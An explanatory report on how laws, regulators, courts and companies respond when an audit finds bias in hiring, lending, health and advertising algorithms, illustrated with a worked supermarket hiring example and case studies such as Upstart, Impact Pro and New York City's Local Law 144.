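Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, as compiled by Osborne Clarke, a provider with "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform deployers. If the system also threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools.

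Deployers will also have to act. If an employer has reason to think that a tool threatens those rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend the tool's use.

An impact ratio of 0.67 would not automatically trigger either duty. EU discrimination law lets an employer justify some unequal results, and the Act doesn't specify how large a gap gives a provider "reason to consider" that something is wrong. A provider could therefore study the figures for months and still maintain that its duty to act "immediately" had not begun. It could avoid that ambiguity by setting its own thresholds in its monitoring plan, but Article 72 doesn't require it to.

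Article 73 has firmer deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or probably did. The latest date depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
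| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

Unlawful discrimination against job applicants seems to belong in the last row. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A vendor that retrained its ranker on the first day could break this rule. It would be safer to stop using the ranker's scores, save a working copy and notify the authority before changing anything.

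Article 79 sets the default action that Article 20 lacks. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to take corrective action within 15 working days or less. If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. This is the strongest procedure in any of these laws, but it starts only when an authority notices the problem.

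#### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, including the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Services that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission added ChatGPT to these services in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

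Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a company to respond in writing whenever its audit report is not "positive". The company has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. Google (2025) published a version of its response without the confidential parts.

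Companies have now published three rounds of audits, starting with reports from 19 providers at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that these first reports disclosed some compliance benchmarks that the platforms had set for themselves. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines how all 19 reports covered the rules on assessing and reducing risks to society, and finds that most auditors checked that the paperwork existed. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

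Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on the risk rules, partly because X had not properly examined how its recommender system affects those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was already investigating and might reach a different view. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group, which reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. That would justify a cautious opinion, but an auditor could still report what its own evidence showed. Albert points out that giving no opinion removes a second check where it would be most useful.

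The overall fall in negative audit opinions may not mean that platforms are complying better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself. The published shares of positive, qualified and negative opinions add up to 100%, so they leave out every obligation on which an auditor withheld an opinion. If auditors give 11 negative opinions in 100 one year and withhold five of them the next, the negative share falls to 6 in 95, or 6%, even if no platform changes anything. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before.

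Some of the improvement is probably real. For instance, negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared. But KPMG reports more negative opinions on handling users' complaints, and 43% of reports were negative on whether services promptly told users about moderation decisions and how to challenge them. The overall verdict was negative for 84% of services in the first round and 83% in the second.

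The third round, still incomplete in early December 2026, includes a finding that remains unresolved past its deadline. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, saying it would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

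A duty to respond therefore doesn't settle a disagreement between a company and its auditor. Someone with power over the company has to, and the European Commission intended the audits to inform its supervision. The Commission can fine platforms, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. That fine did not concern the risk rules on which FTI had faulted X a year earlier.

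#### The US federal stop-use rule

The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets safeguards for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, including testing, monitoring, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". An agency must also stop if it cannot adequately reduce a system's risks.

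The rule gives agencies some ways to avoid its safeguards. It exempts small, temporary pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. The agency also decides which of its AI uses are high-impact.

Agencies had to introduce the safeguards by 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their published lists of AI uses. Several agencies had acted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them.

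Other agencies avoided the requirement by reclassifying their systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the timing is suspicious, and outsiders can't check how staff use the tools. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its own list showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review.

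Five departments had posted no update, including Justice and Homeland Security. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs of their faces. FedScoop found one waiver, for a document search tool that its agency didn't classify as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers because they could reclassify a system or miss the deadline instead.

The rule did get some systems switched off, which New York's law is not designed to do. It is unclear how much this protected people, because nobody published how risky the retired systems were or how many people they affected. Vought also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system that should have been switched off can't use the memorandum to make the agency comply.

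#### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado has proposed a statistical trigger. A 2021 law, SB 21-169, bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance drafted a test for life insurers, which it had not made final by late 2025. The insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates after allowing for factors such as age and smoking. If a group's rate differed significantly from that of white applicants, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to test its data variables one by one to find which contributed to the difference. A similar rule, with a 5% limit, would cover prices.

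This design avoids two common mistakes by requiring a gap to be both statistically significant and reasonably large, and by triggering an investigation instead of a verdict. Its weakness is that a five-point gap is a larger relative difference when approval rates are low. If an insurer approved 10% of one group and 6% of another, the ratio would be 0.6, but the four-point gap would require no further testing.

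#### The finance finding under each law

The DSA doesn't cover a supermarket's hiring tool. The table shows what the other laws would require after the finance finding and after the pooled result for finance and warehouse jobs. The last three rows assume, respectively, that the employer is in the EU after December 2027, is a US federal agency, and faces a version of Colorado's draft test written for hiring.

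| Law | Finance jobs alone: ratio 0.67 | Both jobs pooled: ratio 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Publish 0.67; no further action | Publish 0.95; no further action |
| EU AI Act | Suspend and correct the tool if the gap points to a breach or a threat to rights | No obvious reason to act |
| Federal stop-use rule | Reduce the adverse impact, or stop using the tool if that is impossible | No significant gap to reduce |
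| Colorado's draft test | The gap is 15 points and significant, so test each variable | The gap is 2.5 points and not significant, so no further testing |

Pooling defeats all of these rules, but it wouldn't protect the chain in court, because US employment law assesses adverse impact one position at a time (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

### Triggers from outside

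If an organisation doesn't act on its own findings, a regulator or a court may force it to, even without an audit law.

#### The Rite Aid order

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to a complaint the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in December 2023, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterwards.

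The FTC used its general power over unfair business practices, so it could treat the missing tests as part of the offence. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement. The settlement required the company to delete the photographs and any models built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to test and monitor any other biometric security system it later introduced, tell customers about it, and shut it down if the company couldn't control the risks. Federal agencies cited the ban in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) as an example of enforcing existing law.

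The order now has almost no practical effect, because Rite Aid went bankrupt for a second time and closed its last stores in October 2025. Rite Aid had also stopped using the technology about three years before the complaint, so the order could prevent a repetition but did not shorten the original harm. Its terms are still a useful model because they combine a duty to monitor with a duty to stop.

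#### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can also go to court themselves. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. He alleges that Workday's recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it wasn't the applicants' employer. *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, a summary by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, explains that the court let the claims proceed because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acts as an agent of its customers. Vendors therefore have a reason to act on bad results even where the audit law puts the duty on employers.

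In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over can join if they applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may number in the millions. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin thought evidence common to the whole group could address the main question, whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40.

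Her ruling did not find that the software discriminates. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact. The trade publication HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The district court had decided the opposite in 2017, and it let claims against Workday continue. Dunham reports that in June 2026 a judge was still considering whether Workday could be liable under California law.

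Lawsuits can expose failures that a compulsory audit misses. New York doesn't require audits to report figures by age, so even a flawless audit there would not test Mobley's claim of age discrimination. A lawsuit can also give applicants access to company records. But more than three years after Mobley sued, the court had still not decided whether the tool was biased, and an employer that waits for a judgment may reject applicants unfairly in the meantime.

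#### The federal retreat from adverse impact

Federal regulators used to be a third source of pressure. In the 2024 joint statement, agencies including the U.S. Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) affirmed that civil rights law applies to automated systems. They warned that flawed data, hidden workings and unsuitable uses could lead to discrimination. The EEOC also supported Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed.

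The policy reversed on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed an order that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when enforcing civil rights law. The EEOC deleted the guidance on AI and adverse impact that it had cited in Mobley's case. In September 2025 it told staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. That December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Its June 2026 opinion against the four-fifths guidelines continued this policy.

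Trump's order rests on the argument that liability for unequal results makes employers treat any gap as presumed discrimination. An employer that fears a lawsuit may then hire by race to balance its figures, which is itself discriminatory, or abandon a demanding test that predicts performance well. These concerns have some basis, because an employer can raise its impact ratio by passing extra applicants at random.

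The main argument against the retreat is that a rule against intentional discrimination covers few software failures. Nobody meant the résumé parser in the earlier example to penalise people with foreign degrees. Disparate impact law doesn't require intent, and it still lets an employer defend a tool that does identify good workers.

The critics of the retreat have the stronger argument when a finding leads to a search for the cause. Fixing the parser to read every degree would close much of the gap without treating anyone differently by race, and would also help the employer find qualified people. The supporters' worry applies mainly to employers that adjust the numbers directly, and a trigger that requires an explanation before any correction would address most of it.

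Despite the EEOC's retreat, applicants can still sue over disparate impact under the federal statute, and states can enforce their own laws. But the EEOC could investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone went to court, while a rejected applicant usually has no evidence beyond the rejection. Now that the EEOC no longer looks for these cases, more of them depend on the employer's own triggers.

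## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

The supermarket chain has stopped using its tool to reject applicants for finance jobs while it investigates the low impact ratio for Black applicants. It needs to know the cause before it changes anything, because a correction that removes one kind of bias may do nothing about another.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | Sign that points to it | Usual remedy |
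|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the model predicts a poor stand-in for what matters | Predictions of the target are equally accurate for each group, but people with the same score differ in what matters | Choose a new target and retrain |
| Unrepresentative data | The model makes more mistakes about a group with few examples in the training data | Collect more examples and retrain |
| Proxy feature: an input useful mainly because it reveals race or sex | Removing the input narrows the gap and barely affects accuracy | Remove or replace the input |
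| Badly set threshold | People just below the cut-off do as well as people just above it | Move the cut-off for everyone |
| Misuse by staff | The gap appears only in some stores, or only after recruiters act on the scores | Train staff, restrict the use or withdraw the tool |

The chain can check its logs for misuse within days. Checking for the other causes takes longer, and finding a wrong target usually requires the vendor's help.

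Suppose the logs show that every store uses the same cut-off and that recruiters follow the instructions. The résumé parser also reads both groups' applications equally well. The vendor then discloses that it trained the finance model to imitate managers' past shortlists, and that experience at a large bank adds more to a score than any other input. The underlying problem is probably the managers' choices. If the vendor only removes the bank input, the retrained model will still be fitted to those choices and can use other inputs to reproduce them.

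### A wrong target in health care

The best-documented case of a wrong target comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that picks out patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had the program's inputs and scores, and later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

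The program predicted how much each patient would cost the following year without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program therefore scored them as healthier than they were. At the score that led to automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

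Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% shows how large the bias was, and a retrained model would not necessarily achieve it. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, the effect was smaller:

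| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it was less accurate depends on which of the two the hospital wanted to find.

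Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the work on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias: at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers kept working with the developer without pay and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. The 84% reduction was measured during development, and the paper does not show that any hospital's patients received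 fairer treatment.

The program was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. According to Government Technology, two New York State departments told UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019 to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying that the model was "highly predictive of cost" and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The first point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, since accurate cost predictions caused the bias, and the enrolment figures weaken the second point.

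*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that every audit should identify who chose a system's objective and which alternatives they considered. This case supports that argument, because an auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the program. The check need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to find which of the three targets produced the least bias.

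A wrong target also affects the choice of inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this effect using the same health-care problem. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are sicker but visit less often. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but lower the scores of people who need help.

### Why the chain can't use two cut-offs

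For finance jobs, the tool selects 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 450 of 1,000 white ones. If the number of white applicants selected stays the same, the chain needs to select 60 more Black applicants per 1,000 to reach an impact ratio of 0.8, and 150 more to reach parity. If it can only interview 750 people in total, it needs to select about 33 more Black applicants and 33 fewer white ones to reach 0.8, or 75 more and 75 fewer to reach parity.

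US law forbids the quickest way to get these numbers, a lower cut-off for Black applicants, even if the employer's aim is to remove a disparity. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. With cut-offs of 70 for white applicants and 64 for Black ones, for example, a person who scores 66 would pass or fail because of race alone. Before the Act, public employment offices had been reporting some applicants' scores relative to their own racial group, a practice known as race-norming.

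Discarding test results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. Before discarding results for that reason, an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The court did allow employers to consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair chance, as long as they do so before giving it.

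The chain can therefore still change the target, remove the bank input, move the cut-off for everyone or choose a different model. Each of these applies the same rule to every applicant.

### Moving the cut-off for everyone

A common cut-off is easy to change, but lowering it enough to correct a disparity can mean selecting many more applicants. Suppose each group's scores follow a normal curve with the same spread. To raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.8, the chain would have to lower the cut-off until it selected about 585 Black applicants and 730 white ones, for a total of 1,315 people to interview instead of 750.

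Black applicants would gain less than the new ratio suggests. Lowering the cut-off would shrink the gap in selection rates only from 15 percentage points to 14.5, and would raise Black applicants' likelihood of rejection from 1.27 to 1.54 times that of white applicants. The change makes sense if the people just below the old cut-off could do the job, but it does little to fix a model that ranks the groups unfairly.

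British police faced a similar trade-off with a facial recognition system that searches the Police National Database. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory found that, at some settings, the system produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised the match threshold, which reduced the bias, but reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A threshold change is easy to undo, so the chain should record who may change the threshold and monitor the setting itself.

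### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well while selecting different people. A developer can look for a fairer one in four steps:

1. Train many versions with different combinations of inputs and different settings.
2. Measure each version's accuracy and impact ratios on data it did not learn from.
3. Discard any version whose accuracy falls by more than a limit fixed in advance.
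4. Choose the version with the smallest disparity among the rest, provided that it doesn't harm another group.

The third step has caused the most argument. The parties disagreed about it in a rare public test of the method, which involved Upstart, a company whose models help lenders decide on consumer loans. A borrowers' group had criticised Upstart's use of data about applicants' education. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model.

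Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found no strong evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but it did find significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. Removing suspicious inputs would therefore not have been enough.

The search produced two main candidates. Relman Colfax measured accuracy with an error score, where higher is worse, and estimated how much the existing Upstart model's score would vary by chance. The score typically varied by 10 points, so the monitor treated any alternative within 10 points as comparably accurate.

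| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Would probably have recommended it | Would not recommend it |

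The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. All three models predicted too many defaults, and nobody knows how many of the people Upstart rejected would have repaid.

Upstart objected that it depends on outside investors who are sensitive to small losses of accuracy. Upstart compares two models on the same sets of loans and measures the difference directly. The monitor replied that even a real difference may be too small to matter. To test this, it trained a baseline model and a fairer model on older loans. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of the later loans. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously because it had used some later data to choose the fairer model's inputs.

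Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, since testing both on the same loans removes much of the chance variation. But the monitor is more convincing on how to use the result. If an alternative must match a model that its developer has optimised for accuracy, a company may "rarely if ever" adopt one, as the monitor warned. However, the monitor's 10-point limit depends on the number of test samples. With more samples it would have been closer to 5, even though a given loss of accuracy would have cost investors just as much. A limit based on practical consequences seems better. Some lenders already accept a 5% fall in accuracy before they rebuild a model, so they would have little reason to reject a smaller fall that makes lending fairer.

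The parties never resolved this dispute. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio is significantly low and below 0.90. But it planned to reduce disparities with its newest search technique only when a ratio was below 0.80, citing operating costs. It also replaced the model under study before the monitor finished, so nobody tested Model 2 on real applicants. Upstart told the monitor that its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

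Relman Colfax compares its approach with "banding" in employment tests, where an employer treats scores within a narrow range as equal because the differences are mostly measurement error. Courts have accepted banding. For example, the chain could give a further work exercise to everyone within a few points of the cut-off, whatever their race.

It could also run its own search. Suppose the vendor tries several versions on last year's applications. To measure accuracy, experts read 1,000 of the applications without seeing names or scores, and the chain counts how often each version's results match the experts' judgments.

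| Version | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 300 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 78.0% |
| Without the bank input | 340 | 445 | 0.76 | 77.9% |
| Trained on marks in an accounting exercise | 390 | 440 | 0.89 | 77.5% |
| With most inputs removed | 425 | 435 | 0.98 | 71.0% |

Removing only the bank input still leaves the ratio below 0.8. The third version makes five more mistakes per 1,000 applications than the current model, and the fourth makes 70 more. The third is the sensible choice, and the chain would find it hard to defend keeping the current model.

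### Correcting the results of advertising

A company can also leave its main model in place and add a second system to correct the results. In June 2022 Meta settled a federal lawsuit alleging that its software discriminated in choosing which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, stopped using one advertising tool for housing, and built a "Variance Reduction System".

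The settlement compares the people who were eligible to see an advertisement with the people who saw it. If women are 50% of the eligible users but receive 58% of the views, the variance by sex is 8%. The targets specify what share of advertisements must stay within 10% and within 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the figures. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for advertisements with at least 300 views from May to August 2024:

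| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

The results for race had improved since late 2023, when Guidehouse recorded 81.3% and 58.8%. This is stronger evidence that a correction worked than the Upstart reports provide, because it comes from real advertisements and an outsider repeated the calculation.

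The evidence has limits. Meta estimated users' race from surnames and places of residence, and Guidehouse found that the results depended on how confident an estimate had to be before it was counted. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals Meta supplied and tested the earlier steps with artificial data. About one advertisement in six still had a variance by race above 10%, which the targets allow. The measure also doesn't show whether anyone found a home. In January 2023 the Justice Department expected court oversight under the settlement, and with it the outside checks, to last until 27 June 2026.

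### Retesting on fresh data

The new version's ratio of 0.89 comes from the same applications the chain used to choose it, so it is probably too high. If a vendor tries 50 versions that are equally fair, one will look best by luck. The chain should keep some past applications out of the search and use them once, to test the chosen version. It should then repeat the test on new applicants, whose qualifications may differ from last year's.

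A retest that is too small can make a failed correction look like a success. If the correction did nothing, the chain might have 60 new applicants from each group after about three weeks and select 18 Black applicants and 27 white ones. These are the same rates as before, 30% and 45%, but *z* is only 1.7, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant gap.

The chain should instead check whether the new results rule out the old gap of 15 percentage points. After six months it will have about 500 applicants from each group. If it selects 39% of one group and 44% of the other, the gap is 5 points, with a 95% range from about −1 to 11. Because that range excludes 15, it is good evidence of an improvement, though it doesn't prove that the groups have equal chances. In the meantime, the chain can use the sequential tests described earlier to watch for a new gap.

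The retest should cover every job and every group. The same tool already selects Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants for warehouse jobs. If the vendor installs the new version there too and it selects 50 more of every 1,000 Black applicants, the ratio for white applicants falls from 0.83 to 0.77. The chain could avoid this by using the new version only for finance jobs.

Relman Colfax set useful limits on such side effects. It would not recommend a model that created a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted another group's risk much less accurately.

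An early version of Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate wrongly flagged too many applicants who were not Dutch. The city changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the bias shrank. But in a live pilot, the model was biased against Dutch citizens and women instead, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers. The pilot protected applicants because Amsterdam acted on these results and abandoned the model.

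Withdrawing a tool may not end the bias either, because the managers whose choices trained the model may still be making the same choices. If the chain goes back to having recruiters read every finance application, it should calculate their selection rates too.

### People the old system already rejected

Repairing the model changes only future decisions. Over the past year, the chain's tool rejected 150 more Black finance applicants than it would have if it had rejected them at the same rate as white applicants. Nobody can identify exactly which of the 700 rejected Black applicants make up the 150, because a fairer tool would also have rejected some of the people the old one selected.

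The chain can run the new version on everyone it rejected, whatever their race. Suppose it selects 160 of the rejected Black applicants and 60 of the rejected white ones. A person can then review all 220 applications, and the chain can interview the suitable applicants for the next vacancy. This is easier to defend under *Ricci* than cancelling the original results, because everyone faces the same test and nobody loses a job offer.

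Some of the harm will remain, since a vacancy may have gone to someone else and an applicant may have spent months out of work. If the chain hires one in ten of the people the tool selects, the 150 lost selections amount to about 15 lost jobs. When nobody can identify who would have got those jobs, one solution is to estimate the total loss and divide it among everyone who had a real chance.

The Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide which recipients of a grant for living away from home to check for fraud. The profile didn't include ethnic origin, but it used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, and DUO checked students with a migration background disproportionately often. The government apologised in 2024 and later decided to compensate students penalised after those checks, without requiring each student to prove that bias had caused the penalty.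 Some of the money will go to students who did break the rules, but only the agency's records could have provided that proof.

The chain can offer redress only if it still has the old applications, scores and contact details. A short retention period protects applicants' privacy but can erase the only list of people who are owed a new review. When an audit finds a serious gap, the chain should therefore pause deleting those records before it starts to repair the model.

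## Whether compulsory audits have changed what companies do

The supermarket chain in the example investigated its low ratio and corrected its tool, although New York City's law would have required it only to publish the figure. Researchers would need selection rates from before and after enforcement began in July 2023 to learn whether the law has made real employers treat applicants more fairly, and hardly any employer published them before then. The available evidence instead covers whether the city looked for violations and whether employers published audits.

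### How New York City enforced its law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected financial watchdog, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

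The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. To find out why, the state auditors phoned 311, the city's line for questions and complaints, and raised problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. The sample was only 12 calls, of which three arrived, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a blog by a seller of compliance documents. The true share of lost calls could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and even the low end would be bad. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells services related to the law.

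Routing calls correctly would not have produced many more complaints. Suppose an employer uses an unaudited tool on 1,000 applicants without telling them. If 5% suspect that software rejected them, and one in ten of those calls the city, the city gets five calls. At the misrouting rate the state auditors found, only one of those would reach the department. With correct routing all five would, but the other 995 applicants would still not have complained.

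The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. A company may account for more than one of the 17, and nobody has ruled on whether the companies broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Both reviews therefore covered only employers that had made some attempt to comply and missed any that had published nothing.

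Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led the department, testified to the City Council in June 2025, about five months before the Comptroller's report. She said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). These constraints were real but explain only part of the failure. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had technical staff who could help, but the department seldom asked them. Its reviewers also did not use the department's own enforcement workbook.

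In its reply to the Comptroller, the department cited its limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak, because the department could have found such evidence only through the complaint line and the reviews that the state auditors found defective. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, technical help with reviews, and demonstrations of tools.

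Timko and Schmidt also report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified. These refusals left the department dependent on complaints. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office found that the law does allow such investigations, but that the department rarely made them.

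The department has since changed its leadership and its approach to enforcement. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead it. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the department's early cases under Levine, including a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. None of the cases it describes concerned Local Law 144.

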